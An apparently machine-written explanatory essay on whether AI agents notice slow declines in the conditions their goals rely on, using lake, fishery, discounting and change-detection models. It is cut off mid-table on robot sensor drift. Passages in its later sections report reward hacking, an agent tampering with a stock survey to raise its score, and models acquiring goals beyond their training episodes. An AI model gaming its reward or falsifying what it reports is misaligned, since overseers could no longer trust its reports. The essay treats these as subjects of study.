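# Whether AI agents can detect slow erosion of the conditions their goals depend on

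## Slow variables and why a goal can depend on them

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that works toward a goal over many steps. At each step the model reads its instructions and any information it has received, chooses an action such as placing an order or editing a file, and receives the result. Most agents also keep a memory, often a file of notes, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Such an agent can work for a long time on tasks like keeping a shop stocked, maintaining a program, or deciding how much a fishing fleet catches.

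The score used to judge a job usually covers less than the job requires. Weekly sales don't measure whether customers will come back, and a count of finished features doesn't measure whether anyone can still change the code next year. Here, a supporting condition is something an agent's goal depends on but its score does not directly measure. An agent can meet its target every week while eroding a supporting condition, until it can no longer meet the target. Researchers have only recently begun to study whether agents notice this in time, but ecologists have studied the same problem in human managers for decades, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

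### Two speeds

Ecologists distinguish fast variables from slow ones. A fast variable responds within the period over which someone usually observes the system, as this week's catch does. A slow variable changes much more slowly than the outcomes people watch, and it governs how those outcomes behave. Carpenter and Turner's *Hares and Tortoises* (2000) takes its title from the pair. In mathematical form, with x fast and y slow:

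$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x, y), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = e \cdot g(x, y), \qquad e \text{ small}$$

The functions f and g describe how each quantity responds to both. The small number e sets the difference in speed. If e is 0.01, y takes roughly a hundred times as long as x to change by a comparable amount. So x settles before y changes noticeably, and at most moments x is near a level where f(x, y) = 0. That level depends on y. Someone who watches only x sees it fluctuate around a seemingly steady value and has little reason to suspect that the value is changing.

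Carpenter, Brock and Hanson (1999) write in *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management* that people who exploit or study a resource tend to concentrate on its fast variables, while collapses and surprises often come from the slow ones.

### Phosphorus in a lake

Rain washes phosphorus from farmland into lakes, where algae feed on it. The phosphorus in the water largely decides whether a lake is clear or green. Much of it sinks into the mud, and under some conditions the mud releases it again. Batt, Eason and Garmestani (2019), in *Time scale of resilience loss*, modelled this exchange with X for phosphorus in the water and M for phosphorus in the sediment, both in grams per square metre:

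$$\frac{dX}{dt} = I - (s+h)X + rMR, \qquad \frac{dM}{dt} = sX - bM - rMR, \qquad R = \frac{X^8}{2.4^8 + X^8}$$

I is the yearly input of phosphorus from the land. Phosphorus sinks out of the water at a rate s = 0.7 a year and leaves through the outflow at h = 0.15. Deep burial removes it from the sediment at b = 0.001, and r = 0.019 is the fastest rate at which the sediment can release it back into the water. R switches from close to 0 in clean water to close to 1 once X is well above 2.4. At these rates, the water adjusts within a year or two, while the sediment of a clean lake loses phosphorus about a thousand times more slowly.

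The switch creates a positive feedback, because more phosphorus in the water draws more out of the mud. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) explain that such a feedback can, under some conditions, give one system two alternative stable states. With the constants above and the input held at 1.0, the water settles at about 1.21 when the mud holds 400 grams of phosphorus, and at about 1.33 when it holds 780 grams. Nearly doubling the slow variable therefore raises the fast one by about a tenth. At about 783 grams, the low resting level disappears and the water equation balances only near 18.7, about fourteen times higher. This amount is a tipping point, a level of a slow variable beyond which the system moves abruptly to another state.

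In the full model, Batt and colleagues found that the clear state vanishes once the input exceeds 0.9976, while the murky state vanishes only when the input falls below 0.5195. Between those values, the lake's state depends on its history, which is called hysteresis. At an input of 0.7, for example, the water can settle at about 0.83 or about 3.77. If the lake turns murky at an input of 1.0, managers must cut the input roughly in half to make it clear again. *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States* reports a similar gap in another lake model, PCLake, and adds that between the two critical inputs, one strong disturbance, such as cutting the water plants, can switch the lake's state.

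A system can also pass its threshold without any visible jump, so a manager who has seen no jump cannot conclude that the threshold still lies ahead. Batt and colleagues simulated the lake twice. In one run they raised the input in steps and held it at each step for 200 years, and the water changed abruptly once the input crossed the upper critical value. In the other they raised the input smoothly over a total of 200 years. The input crossed the same value at about year 170, but the water phosphorus kept rising gradually until the run ended because the lake lagged so far behind its equilibrium. Walker and Meyers (2004) describe a similar lag in dry rangeland. Once shrubs are dense enough, too little grass remains to carry the fires that used to burn the shrubs back. That feedback changes suddenly, but the vegetation may take a long time to follow.

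Researchers dispute how common such tipping points are outside models, even in lakes. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, examined 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States and found no sign of two alternative states. Algae rose with nutrients, and the relation became clearer as the data were averaged over more years. In the 99 lakes with five years of data, nutrients explained about 71 percent of the variation in algae in single years and about 84 percent in five-year means. The finding does not refute the sediment model, which describes deep lakes, but it is a good reason not to assume that every slow decline leads to a tipping point.

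The evidence for the slow build-up is stronger. The soil of the surrounding farms also stores phosphorus, and this store changes even more slowly than the one in the mud. Carpenter and colleagues note that a small fraction of the soil's phosphorus would be enough to turn a catchment's waters severely green. Carpenter points out in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* that little of it reaches the water in any one year.

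### A fishery with a constant catch

A supporting condition can collapse even where nature supplies no tipping point, because a fixed target can create one. The standard model of a fish stock shows how. It assumes logistic growth: a small stock grows slowly because few fish are breeding, a crowded one because food runs short, and growth peaks in between. As Li, Liu and Tu (2026), in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, set out, the peak lies at half the stock that the waters can carry. Suppose the waters carry 100 units and the stock S grows each year by

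$$G(S) = 0.4\,S\left(1 - \frac{S}{100}\right)$$

At S = 50 this comes to 10 units a year, the maximum sustainable yield, which is the largest harvest per period that the stock can replace indefinitely.

Now give an agent a stock of 60 and a target of 10.5 units a year, five percent too many. The stock changes at the rate

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = 0.4\,S\left(1 - \frac{S}{100}\right) - 10.5 = -0.004\left[(S-50)^2 + 125\right]$$

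The bracket is always positive, so the stock falls at every level. Integrating gives the time it takes to fall from 60 to any lower level S:

$$t = 22.36\left[\arctan\frac{10}{11.18} - \arctan\frac{S-50}{11.18}\right]$$

For S = 0 the answer is about 46.5 years. The last column below adds the same textbook model's assumption that the catch from a day's fishing is proportional to the stock.

| Stock | Year reached | Growth per year | Net change per year | Catch per year | Effort needed (start = 1) |
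|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 9.6 | −0.9 | 10.5 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 16.3 | 10.0 | −0.5 | 10.5 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 32.6 | 9.6 | −0.9 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 40.0 | 8.4 | −2.1 | 10.5 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 43.5 | 6.4 | −4.1 | 10.5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 45.3 | 3.6 | −6.9 | 10.5 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 46.5 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

The catch stays the same every year until the stock runs out. The stock takes about 33 of the 46 years to fall from 60 to 40 units, but loses its last 20 units in three years. The early trend is also misleading, because the decline slows from 0.9 units a year to 0.5 over the first 16 years. An agent that measured the stock perfectly at that point and assumed the decline would continue at that rate would predict another hundred years of fishing, when only thirty remain.

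The longer the agent waits, the more it must cut its catch to stop the decline. At any time before year 33, a catch of 9.6, less than a tenth below the target, would be enough. At a stock of 20, the agent would have to reduce its catch to 6.4, a cut of almost 40 percent, and would have three years left to decide. A constant catch target also creates a tipping point. Under a constant catch of 9.6, a stock of 60 holds steady and recovers from small losses. A stock of 40 also holds steady, but if one bad season pushes it below 40, the same catch will drive it to zero.

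A fleet that holds its effort constant instead of its catch also lands 10.5 units a year at the start, but its catch drops as the fish become scarcer. Under the same equations, the stock settles at about 56 and the catch at about 9.8, a small loss that is visible in the landings. The agent that fishes harder to meet its target removes that signal from its own sales figures.

### Four steps from decline to response

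Four things have to happen for an agent to notice that a supporting condition is declining and protect it. The decline must leave a trace in data the agent can get. The agent must keep a baseline, which is a record of earlier conditions. It must infer from comparing the baseline with the present that something has changed, and then it must act. A failure at any of these steps is enough to lose the fishery.

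Evidence of the erosion may be in data that nobody collects. In the fishery, landings carry no information about the stock until the end, but hours at sea carry a good deal, since effort has risen by half before year 33. An agent that receives only landings cannot work out the hours at sea from them. It is also not always obvious which data to ask for. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Principle 3 Manage slow variables and feedbacks* (2016) acknowledges that identifying the key slow variables is often hard in practice. Even careful measurement can miss them. *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes* (Schindler, 2012) argues that lake managers relied too much on short experiments in bottles and enclosures, which leave out gradual changes in what the sediment releases.

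A baseline matters because most signs of decline can't be interpreted on their own. Effort of 1.5 is alarming only if a record shows that it used to be 1.0. A short record is less helpful, because an agent that could measure the stock but remembered only the past ten years would see a loss of about a tenth in the middle of the decline. Up-to-date measurements can also cost money, which seems wasted in good years. Carpenter and colleagues modeled this in a simulation of people deciding how much phosphorus to let into a lake. A running average of the previous ten periods was free, but people had to pay for the latest reading and a better forecasting model. The share of people paying for the better information was generally falling just before an outbreak of pollution and rose sharply right afterwards.

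An agent with both data and a baseline can still draw the wrong conclusion. In another of these simulations, an elected board set the phosphorus limit using estimates of how well the lake could clean itself. After a long spell of clean water, those estimates could become too optimistic, and the board then allowed too much phosphorus in. Meanwhile, phosphorus kept building up in the mud. The same work also describes the opposite error. Someone who assumes that the lake responds linearly underestimates its capacity and is stricter than necessary. More data does not correct this error, because the estimate converges on the wrong value.

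Acting means lowering the catch, spending a week on repairs, or telling a person who has the authority to do either. A supporting condition can also survive when the agent does none of these things. The fleet with constant effort never detects anything, yet its fish stock survives, so a healthy stock at the end of an experiment is weak evidence that the agent was watching it.

### Seeing a decline and carrying on

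An agent that doesn't notice the stock shrinking and an agent that notices but keeps fishing produce the same harvest record, a level catch and then none. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs other evidence, such as the agent's regular estimates of the stock or its notes to itself. If the estimate stays near 60 while the stock falls to 40, the agent has failed to detect the decline. If the estimate falls with the stock but the catch stays at 10.5, the problem is the agent's goals or the limits on what it is allowed to do.

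An agent may keep fishing a declining stock for several reasons. Its instructions may set a target it has no authority to change. Other users may be drawing on the same stock, so the agent's restraint would mostly benefit them. Or the agent may give future catches little weight. Li and colleagues note that even a sole owner with full control may rationally liquidate a stock when other investments grow faster than the fish do.

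Carpenter and colleagues modelled a manager who knows every constant of the lake and measures the water, mud and soil each year without error. The manager cannot foresee random surges of phosphorus but knows how likely they are, and chooses the share of farms allowed to use phosphorus intensively that gives the most discounted benefit, which is about 55 percent. However, the lake's clear state becomes less stable once the share passes 35 percent, and at 55 percent an ordinary surge is more than half the size needed to tip the lake out of it. Eventually a surge does so. Carpenter and colleagues warn against generalising from this one numerical example, but better monitoring would not have helped this manager, who already measured the lake perfectly and accepted the risk.

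## How a short horizon changes what is worth noticing

The lake manager who measured everything and still accepted a collapse was discounting, which means giving later benefits less weight than earlier ones. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1. An agent multiplies a reward by γ for each step the reward lies in the future, so a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value. A reward of 1 at every step forever is then worth

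$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

An agent's effective horizon is the sum of the discount weights it gives to future rewards. At a discount factor of 0.95 a year the horizon is 20 years, and at 0.90 it is 10. At 0.95, the years after the twentieth still carry about 36 percent of the total weight, so the horizon is not a cut-off. It also depends on the length of a step. An agent that decides weekly and discounts by 0.95 a week has an effective horizon of 20 weeks, and it gives a reward one year away about 7 percent of the weight of an immediate one.

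In the fishery, the stock starts at 60 units, the largest sustainable catch is 10 units a year, and a catch of 10.5 wipes out the stock after about 46 years. Suppose the agent must choose one of these two catches and stick to it.

| Discount factor per year | Effective horizon | Value of catching 10 forever | Value of catching 10.5 until the stock runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 years | 200 | about 190 |
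| 0.90 | 10 years | 100 | about 104 |

The extra half unit arrives every year from the start, but the loss begins only in year 46, when a unit of fish counts for about 0.09 at the higher discount factor and less than 0.01 at the lower one. The two plans tie at a discount factor of about 0.937, an effective horizon of 16 years. An agent with a shorter horizon does better by depleting the stock, even if it has measured the decline perfectly. So depletion alone doesn't show that the agent failed to detect the decline.

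### When extinction is the most profitable plan

An owner who can vary the catch has better options than either of these. A fish left in the water is an investment, and its return is the growth it adds to the stock. If fishing costs nothing and the price is constant, the most profitable stock is the one at which this return equals the discount rate ρ = −ln γ:

$$G'(S) = 0.4\left(1 - \frac{S}{50}\right) = \rho$$

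This gives a stock of about 44 at a discount factor of 0.95 and about 37 at 0.90. Starting from 60, the owner would fish down to that level at once and then catch only the yearly growth. Counted as in the table, these plans are worth about 213 and 116. Even the more patient owner, with perfect information, therefore reduces the stock by more than a quarter, but unlike an agent that hasn't noticed the decline, this owner then stops reducing it.

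The mathematician Colin Clark showed in the early 1970s that a sole owner of a fish stock could maximise discounted profit by deliberately driving it to extinction. Economists had argued in 1962 that such an owner would never push the stock below the level of maximum sustainable yield, however high the discount rate. In the simplest version of the model, where a fish costs the same to catch however few remain, extinction maximises profit only if the discount rate exceeds the stock's highest proportional growth rate and catching the last fish is still profitable. The growth rate here is 0.4, so the owner's discount factor would have to be below about 0.67 a year, an effective horizon of about three years.

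Usually, though, scarce fish cost more to find. Clark later studied catches of the form

$$h = qE^{\alpha}S^{\beta}$$

where E is fishing effort, S is the stock and q is a constant. If α + β is greater than 1, extinction is never optimal at any discount rate. If the sum is 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes it optimal. In the earlier table of rising effort, both exponents were 1, so an owner who paid for days at sea would stop before the stock ran out. Fish that swim in dense schools are more exposed, because they stay easy to catch when few are left. An agent whose score counts landings but not fuel is in much the same position with any fish, since the extra effort doesn't lower its score.

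The initial size of the stock can also matter. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Lee and Pannu (1979) dropped the assumption that profit is proportional to the harvest. They found that even when the interest rate exceeds the species' growth potential, extinction is optimal only for small initial stocks.

Economists disagree about how much high discount rates endanger fish stocks in practice. Grafton and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2007 that real fisheries are most profitable when stocks are larger than the level that produces the maximum sustainable yield, and that high discount rates don't threaten extinction. Clark, Munro and Sumaila replied in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources* (2010) that the fear of private owners driving a stock extinct is "not baseless".

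### When monitoring is worth its price

The value of a piece of information is how much it raises the expected value of the best decision an agent can make. If the agent would take the same action whatever it learned, the information has no value.

Suppose the agent thinks the waters are equally likely to carry 100 or 110 units. With 110, the maximum sustainable yield is 11, so an annual catch of 10.5 can continue forever. A survey would show which capacity is right before the agent commits to 10 or 10.5. At a discount factor of 0.95, either catch is worth about 200 on average without the survey. With the survey, the agent takes 10.5 from the richer waters, worth 210, or 10 from the poorer ones, worth 200. The average is then 205, so the survey is worth up to about 5 units, or half a year's catch. At 0.90, the survey is worth nothing because the agent does better with 10.5 in both cases.

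A fixed end date has the same effect even without discounting. If the agent's contract ends in year 30, a catch of 10.5 lasts to the end in either case, and any money spent on measuring the stock is wasted. In the poorer waters, the lower catch does better only if the contract runs for more than about 49 years.

These results depend on the agent having just two options. The impatient owner who plans to fish the stock down to 37 and stop needs to know when it reaches that level. A shorter horizon can therefore lower the stock level at which a measurement matters without making measurement useless.

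When depletion is irreversible, keeping the stock also leaves the agent free to use what it learns later. Write B₁ and B₂ for the benefits in two periods, θ for something unknown until the second, and 0 and 1 for preserving and depleting the stock in the first. The two choices are worth

$$V(0) = B_1(0) + \gamma\,E\big[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\, B_2(1,\theta)\}\big]$$

$$V(1) = B_1(1) + \gamma\,E\big[B_2(1,\theta)\big]$$

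An agent that preserves the stock can choose again once it knows θ. If it plans with average forecasts, it may undervalue preservation, because it replaces the expected maximum with the larger of two averages, which is never greater. But the discount factor γ multiplies the whole advantage of choosing later, so the option is worth little to a very impatient agent.

Sometimes an agent can learn only by taking the risk it wants to avoid. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) models a harvester who knows only the probability that a tipping point lies at each level of reserves. As long as reserves stay above their previous minimum, the harvester runs no risk of crossing the tipping point and learns nothing more about where it is. The harvester can find out whether a lower level is safe only by letting reserves fall to it.

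### The last round

When a player is scored only on catches, fish left in the water at the end of the game are worth nothing. With a stock of 50 and one round left, a sustainable harvest brings in 10 units and taking every fish brings in 50, so a player who plans well will exhaust the stock. If the experimenter has announced the final round, a collapse in that round doesn't show whether the player was tracking the stock.

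Experimenters can avoid this by giving the remaining stock a value or by leaving the end uncertain. If each round is followed by another with probability γ, the chance that the game is still running after t more rounds is γ^t, which is the same weight that a discount factor of γ would give. With γ = 0.95, the game lasts 20 rounds on average.

The future also gives users of a commons a reason to restrain themselves. Li and colleagues derive the condition under which two users keep cooperating if each responds to a single breach by overharvesting forever:

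$$\gamma \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

R is the yearly payoff when both users hold back, P the payoff when neither does, and T the payoff for overharvesting alone. With payoffs of 10, 6 and 14, the discount factor must be at least 0.5 for the threat of ending cooperation to deter overharvesting. If both users know the final year, the threat can't deter them in that year, so they have no reason to hold back in the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Even without a known end, Li and colleagues consider the strategy fragile, because a user can mistake a natural dip in the yield for cheating and end the cooperation for good.

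A game's last round can also help separate shortsightedness from selfishness. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had three language models play games of one to five rounds, including one with a shared stock that collapses below a threshold. They fitted a discount factor to each model's choices and, separately, a probability that it looked only one step ahead. Neither affects the final round, because nothing comes after it. Even there, all three models took more for themselves than their answers to standard preference tests had predicted, so difficulty planning ahead cannot fully explain their choices. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot uniquely separate what a model values from how well it decides.

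### The several horizons of a language-model agent

So far, "horizon" has meant the period an objective covers, such as the fifty years over which an agent is told to maximise the catch. A language-model agent also has a training horizon, set by the length of its training episodes, each of which is one complete attempt at a task. Its working memory has a third horizon, set by how far back its available records go. These can differ widely. An agent with a fifty-year objective may have trained on tasks lasting an hour and may keep notes for ten weeks.

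Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, warn against a similar confusion in research on agents. They distinguish the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can read at once, and whether information persists between steps or sessions. Each can change without the others. They use "time horizon" for a measure of ability, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete with a given reliability. Training can extend this ability. *h1* (2025) reports that training models on chains of school mathematics problems, starting with short chains, improves their performance on longer ones. But a model that can finish a long task may still give no weight to what happens after the task ends.

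A model may not follow the horizon stated in its instructions. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues gave models a questionnaire of choices between smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones. The models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people do, although their preferences varied with the context. The researchers also offered models 20,000 dollars in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years. Only the smaller sum could arrive in time, yet the small model Qwen3-4B chose the larger one about half the time, largely because of the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only frontier ones such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 95 to 100 percent of cases. A model's patience on a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence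 that it will plan to the horizon it is given.

### What short training episodes do

Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent towards actions that earned more reward. Suppose a fishing agent trains in one-year episodes that each start with fully stocked waters. It never earns any reward from the fish it leaves behind, so training does not teach it to spare them. The extreme case is an effective horizon of a single step, with a discount factor of 0, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call myopic optimisation in *MONA*. They point out that the resulting agent can still act coherently over longer periods, just as language models trained to predict the next fragment of text can write whole paragraphs.

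*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether a discount factor of 0 produces short-sighted behaviour. Agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their future selves. Cooperating lowered the current round's reward by half a point and raised the next round's by one point, so an agent that maximised only its immediate reward should have refused, and simple learners did. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Many populations now cooperated, even though the learners still had a discount factor of 0.

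Another algorithm, Q-learning, produced cooperation without any outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time. Because it usually repeated its previous move, it tended to cooperate in rounds where its earlier cooperation was raising its reward, so it overestimated the immediate value of cooperating. These learners were tiny, so the result is weak evidence of how often the same thing happens in language models. But it does show that a short horizon in the reward formula doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. Developers who compare finished agents on months of results and keep the best are also running an outer loop.

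*Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a different reason for doubt. It defines an episode as the period over which training actively penalises a model for failing to optimise, and argues that a model may still acquire goals that extend beyond it. If a company rewards a model each day for decisions that look good for long-term profit, a model whose goal is long-term profit may score well, but so may one whose goal is only the daily reward. The training scores alone may not distinguish them.

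Lengthening the episodes doesn't ensure foresight either. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) explains that a single score at the end of a long episode doesn't show which decisions mattered. An early choice may affect the outcome indirectly and many turns later, and standard training methods become less effective at linking the two. A fishing agent could train on fifty-year episodes and still fail to learn that its catches in year 10 caused the collapse in year 46.

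### Risks of a longer horizon

A longer horizon gives an agent more reason both to protect a slow variable and to manipulate it. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender whose choices gradually changed what users liked and which users stayed. Adding the outer loop made its predictions accurate sooner, but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Farquhar and colleagues likewise found in a simple simulated world that optimising over a longer horizon made reward hacking more likely, where the agent earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. In the fishery, an agent rewarded for the reported stock over fifty years could gain by interfering with the survey.

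Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit later from the changes it made. This greatly reduced the far-sighted behaviour in their simple tests but didn't work well in the news simulation. In a fishery, this would mean sending the agent to new waters every year, which would remove its reasons both to tamper with the survey and to leave any fish.

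Farquhar and colleagues propose a method that keeps the optimisation short-sighted but adds a reward for each action based on an overseer's judgement of its future usefulness. A fishing agent trained this way could learn to hold back, provided the overseer noticed that fish stocks were declining and recognised that a smaller catch was worth more in the long run. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such an agent may miss good strategies its overseer doesn't understand, and they don't recommend the method for current systems.

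## How long it takes to detect a slow decline in noisy data

An overseer, or an agent with good reason to protect its fish, must still tell a shrinking stock from a run of poor survey results. Surveys of the same stock vary by chance from year to year, and in a slow decline the yearly loss can be much smaller than that variation. Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection. Readings arrive one at a time, their distribution changes at an unknown moment, and after each reading the observer uses a rule to decide whether to raise an alarm. The detection delay is the time between the start of the change and the alarm. A false alarm is one raised when no change is under way. The false-alarm rate, written a, is one divided by the average number of readings before a false alarm, so a = 0.0001 means about one false alarm in every 10,000 readings.

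### Adding up weak evidence

The simplest rule, the Shewhart chart, compares each reading with a fixed limit. Factories have long used it for quality control. Xie, Zou and colleagues explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) that the rule wastes the information in past readings. This matters most when the change is small, because no single reading then looks unusual.

The CUSUM procedure, short for "cumulative sum", keeps the information in one running total. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. Suppose that readings normally vary around a known baseline with standard deviation s, and that the agent wants to detect a drop of size δ. Let x_n be the amount by which reading n falls short of the baseline. For noise with a normal distribution, the evidence in that reading is

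$$\ell_n = \frac{\delta}{s^2}\left(x_n - \frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

This is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the reading is after a drop than before one. CUSUM adds up these values but never lets the total go below zero:

$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell_n), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. If δ and s are both 1, for example, each reading adds its shortfall minus one half to W. Shortfalls of 0.2, 1.4, −0.3, 1.1 and 0.9 bring W to 0, 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 1.1. W cannot fall below zero, so a long good period can't build up a negative total that would hide a later drop.

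Before the drop, an average reading lowers the sum of the evidence by δ²/(2s²). After it, an average reading raises the sum by the same amount. The total therefore stays near zero at first and then climbs. A threshold of |log a|, using the natural logarithm, keeps the false-alarm rate at or below a. The average delay is then roughly the threshold divided by the rate of climb:

$$n \approx \frac{2s^2\,|\log a|}{\delta^2}$$

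According to Xie and colleagues, no rule with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay than a slightly modified version of the CUSUM rule, provided the readings are independent and their distributions before and after the change are known.

A lower threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a shift of 0.1 in noise of standard deviation 1, which is too small to see in a plot of the readings. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the shift 60 readings after it happened. With a threshold of 1, it would have raised a false alarm at reading 112, before the shift at reading 500. *Sequential detection of a temporary change in multivariate time series* (Watson, Septier and colleagues, 2021) shows a similar run with a delay of 51 readings. Single runs can have unusually short delays. By a standard approximation, a threshold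 of 2 gives an average delay of about 250 readings and a false alarm about every 1,000 readings.

### The delay for a steady decline

Erosion rarely arrives as a single drop. Suppose instead that the average reading falls by d at every step, so that after i steps it is d·i below the baseline. A detector tuned to this decline gains d²i²/(2s²) of evidence on average at step i. Over n steps this adds up to

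$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{d^2 i^2}{2s^2} \approx \frac{d^2 n^3}{6s^2}$$

The alarm comes roughly when this sum reaches |log a|, which gives the delay n and the loss L by the time of the alarm:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{6s^2\,|\log a|}{d^2}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad L = dn \approx \left(6s^2\,|\log a|\,d\right)^{1/3}$$

With s = 1 and a = 0.0001, the results are:

| Decline per step | Detection delay in steps | Loss at the alarm |
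|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 82 | 0.82 |
| 0.001 | 381 | 0.38 |
| 0.0001 | 1,768 | 0.18 |

A decline ten times slower takes about 4.6 times as long to detect, but the total loss by the time of the alarm is less than half as large. Slowness alone therefore doesn't make erosion undetectable. Detection does take much longer without the old readings. At d = 0.001 and the same false-alarm rate, a Shewhart chart, which uses only the latest reading, would take about 900 steps on average.

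In *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015) derived the same cube-root delay for a group of sensors. They proved that, to a first approximation, no method does better when false alarms are very rare. In *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021) extended the reasoning to changes of other shapes. The delay is roughly the time the expected evidence takes to reach |log a|, provided the evidence grows fast enough. Detection becomes extremely poor if the expected evidence grows only as fast as log n, which can happen when a system gradually returns to normal after a disturbance.

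The formula assumes that the detector is tuned to the right slope, but a rough guess is enough. Tuning it to a slope half or three times the true one lengthens the calculated delay by about a tenth at most. The agent also doesn't need to know that the decline is gradual. Cao and colleagues found that methods designed for a sudden drop were nearly as fast in their simulations, although they were much worse at estimating when the decline had begun, which matters to an agent looking for the cause.

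Allowing a hundred times as many false alarms (a = 0.01 instead of 0.0001) shortens the delay by only about a fifth. Extra data help more, since using eight equally informative sources with independent noise instead of one halves the delay. A fishing agent could therefore combine its surveys with data on hours at sea and the sizes of landed fish.

In the earlier fishery, which starts with 60 units, a small cut in the catch is enough until year 33. Suppose the agent surveys the stock once a year and accepts one false alarm a century. If the survey error has a standard deviation of 6 units, the agent detects the decline after about 13 years, when 52 units remain. If the standard deviation is 18 units, detection takes about 29 years, and 43 units remain. The agent then has about 20 years to make the small cut in the first case and about four in the second.

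A lake leaves less margin for detection. In the sediment model described earlier, the phosphorus in the water rises by only about 0.12 as the lake approaches its tipping point. Suppose an agent measures only the water, and its yearly readings vary by 0.12. With the same false-alarm rate, the alarm would come before the end of a steady 0.12 rise only if the rise took at least 28 years. The actual rise would have to take longer, because most of it comes late.

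### A baseline that moves with the decline

All these delays assume that the agent compares each new reading with a fixed early baseline. An agent that compares recent readings with slightly older ones loses the advantage of a fixed baseline, because the decline lowers both sets of readings.

Suppose the agent averages the last 25 readings and compares the result with the average of the 25 before them. At d = 0.001 and s = 1, the expected gap is 25 × 0.001 = 0.025. Each average has a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2, so the gap has a standard error of 0.2 × √2, or about 0.28, which is more than ten times the expected gap. If the agent raises an alarm whenever the average falls by more than two standard errors, it does so in about 2.8 percent of comparisons during the decline and 2.3 percent when there is no decline.

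Waiting longer doesn't make the decline easier to detect by comparing adjacent 25-step averages. After 1,000 steps the readings have fallen by one standard deviation, but the expected gap between adjacent averages is still 0.025 standard deviations. The latest average would be about five standard errors below a fixed baseline.

Longer windows make a slow decline easier to detect. For the expected gap between the two averages to reach three standard errors, each average would have to cover about 260 steps, so the agent would need a record of more than 500. A similar requirement applies to a detector that searches only recent history for the start of a decline. Cao and colleagues' guarantee for such a detector requires a search window longer than the expected delay, which is 381 steps here.

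Some analysts remove a trend by subtracting each reading from the next, the most extreme form of moving baseline. This turns a steady decline into a constant shift of size d but doubles the variance of the noise. A CUSUM detector that treated the differences as independent and kept the same threshold would take about 37 million steps to detect a decline of 0.001 per step. Cao and colleagues show that, in simulated data from a deteriorating aircraft engine, one sensor's upward trend is plain in the original readings but almost invisible in the differences.

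A fixed baseline also has to be accurate. The average of 25 early readings has a standard error of 0.2, more than half the 0.38 loss that should trigger the alarm. Averaging 400 readings reduces the standard error to 0.05. If the decline had already begun when the agent took those readings, the baseline will be too low.

### Robots with drifting sensors

An agent in a changing environment often has no constant baseline, because its observations depend on what it is doing. It can instead learn to predict its next observation and track its prediction errors. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) tests how well this works when an agent's observations gradually become less accurate.

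Hong trained four simulated robots to move: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the four-legged Ant, and HalfCheetah, a runner. For each robot, Hong also trained a world model, a neural network that predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Each test run lasted up to 1,000 steps. After 300 normal steps, Hong began adding an error to the robot's velocity readings. The error grew by a fixed amount, ε, at each step, and Hong tried 16 values of ε between 0.0001 and 0.5.

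Three families of detectors monitored the squared prediction error. The "Doubt Index" smoothed the error and raised an alarm if it stayed unusually high for several consecutive steps. A variance detector checked for larger fluctuations over 50 steps. A percentile detector compared individual errors with the top 5 or 1 percent of those before the drift. Hong ran 80 episodes for each combination of conditions, for a total of 46,080 in the main experiment with the Doubt Index.

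For every detector, the share of runs with an alarm rose steeply from nearly 0 to nearly 100 percent as the drift became faster. The drift speed at which this rise occurred depended on the robot and the detector's settings. The ranges below are for the Doubt Index.

| Robot | Prediction error without drift | Drift per step at the threshold | Collapse before an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 | No |
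| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 | Yes |
| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 | To a lesser extent |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 | No |

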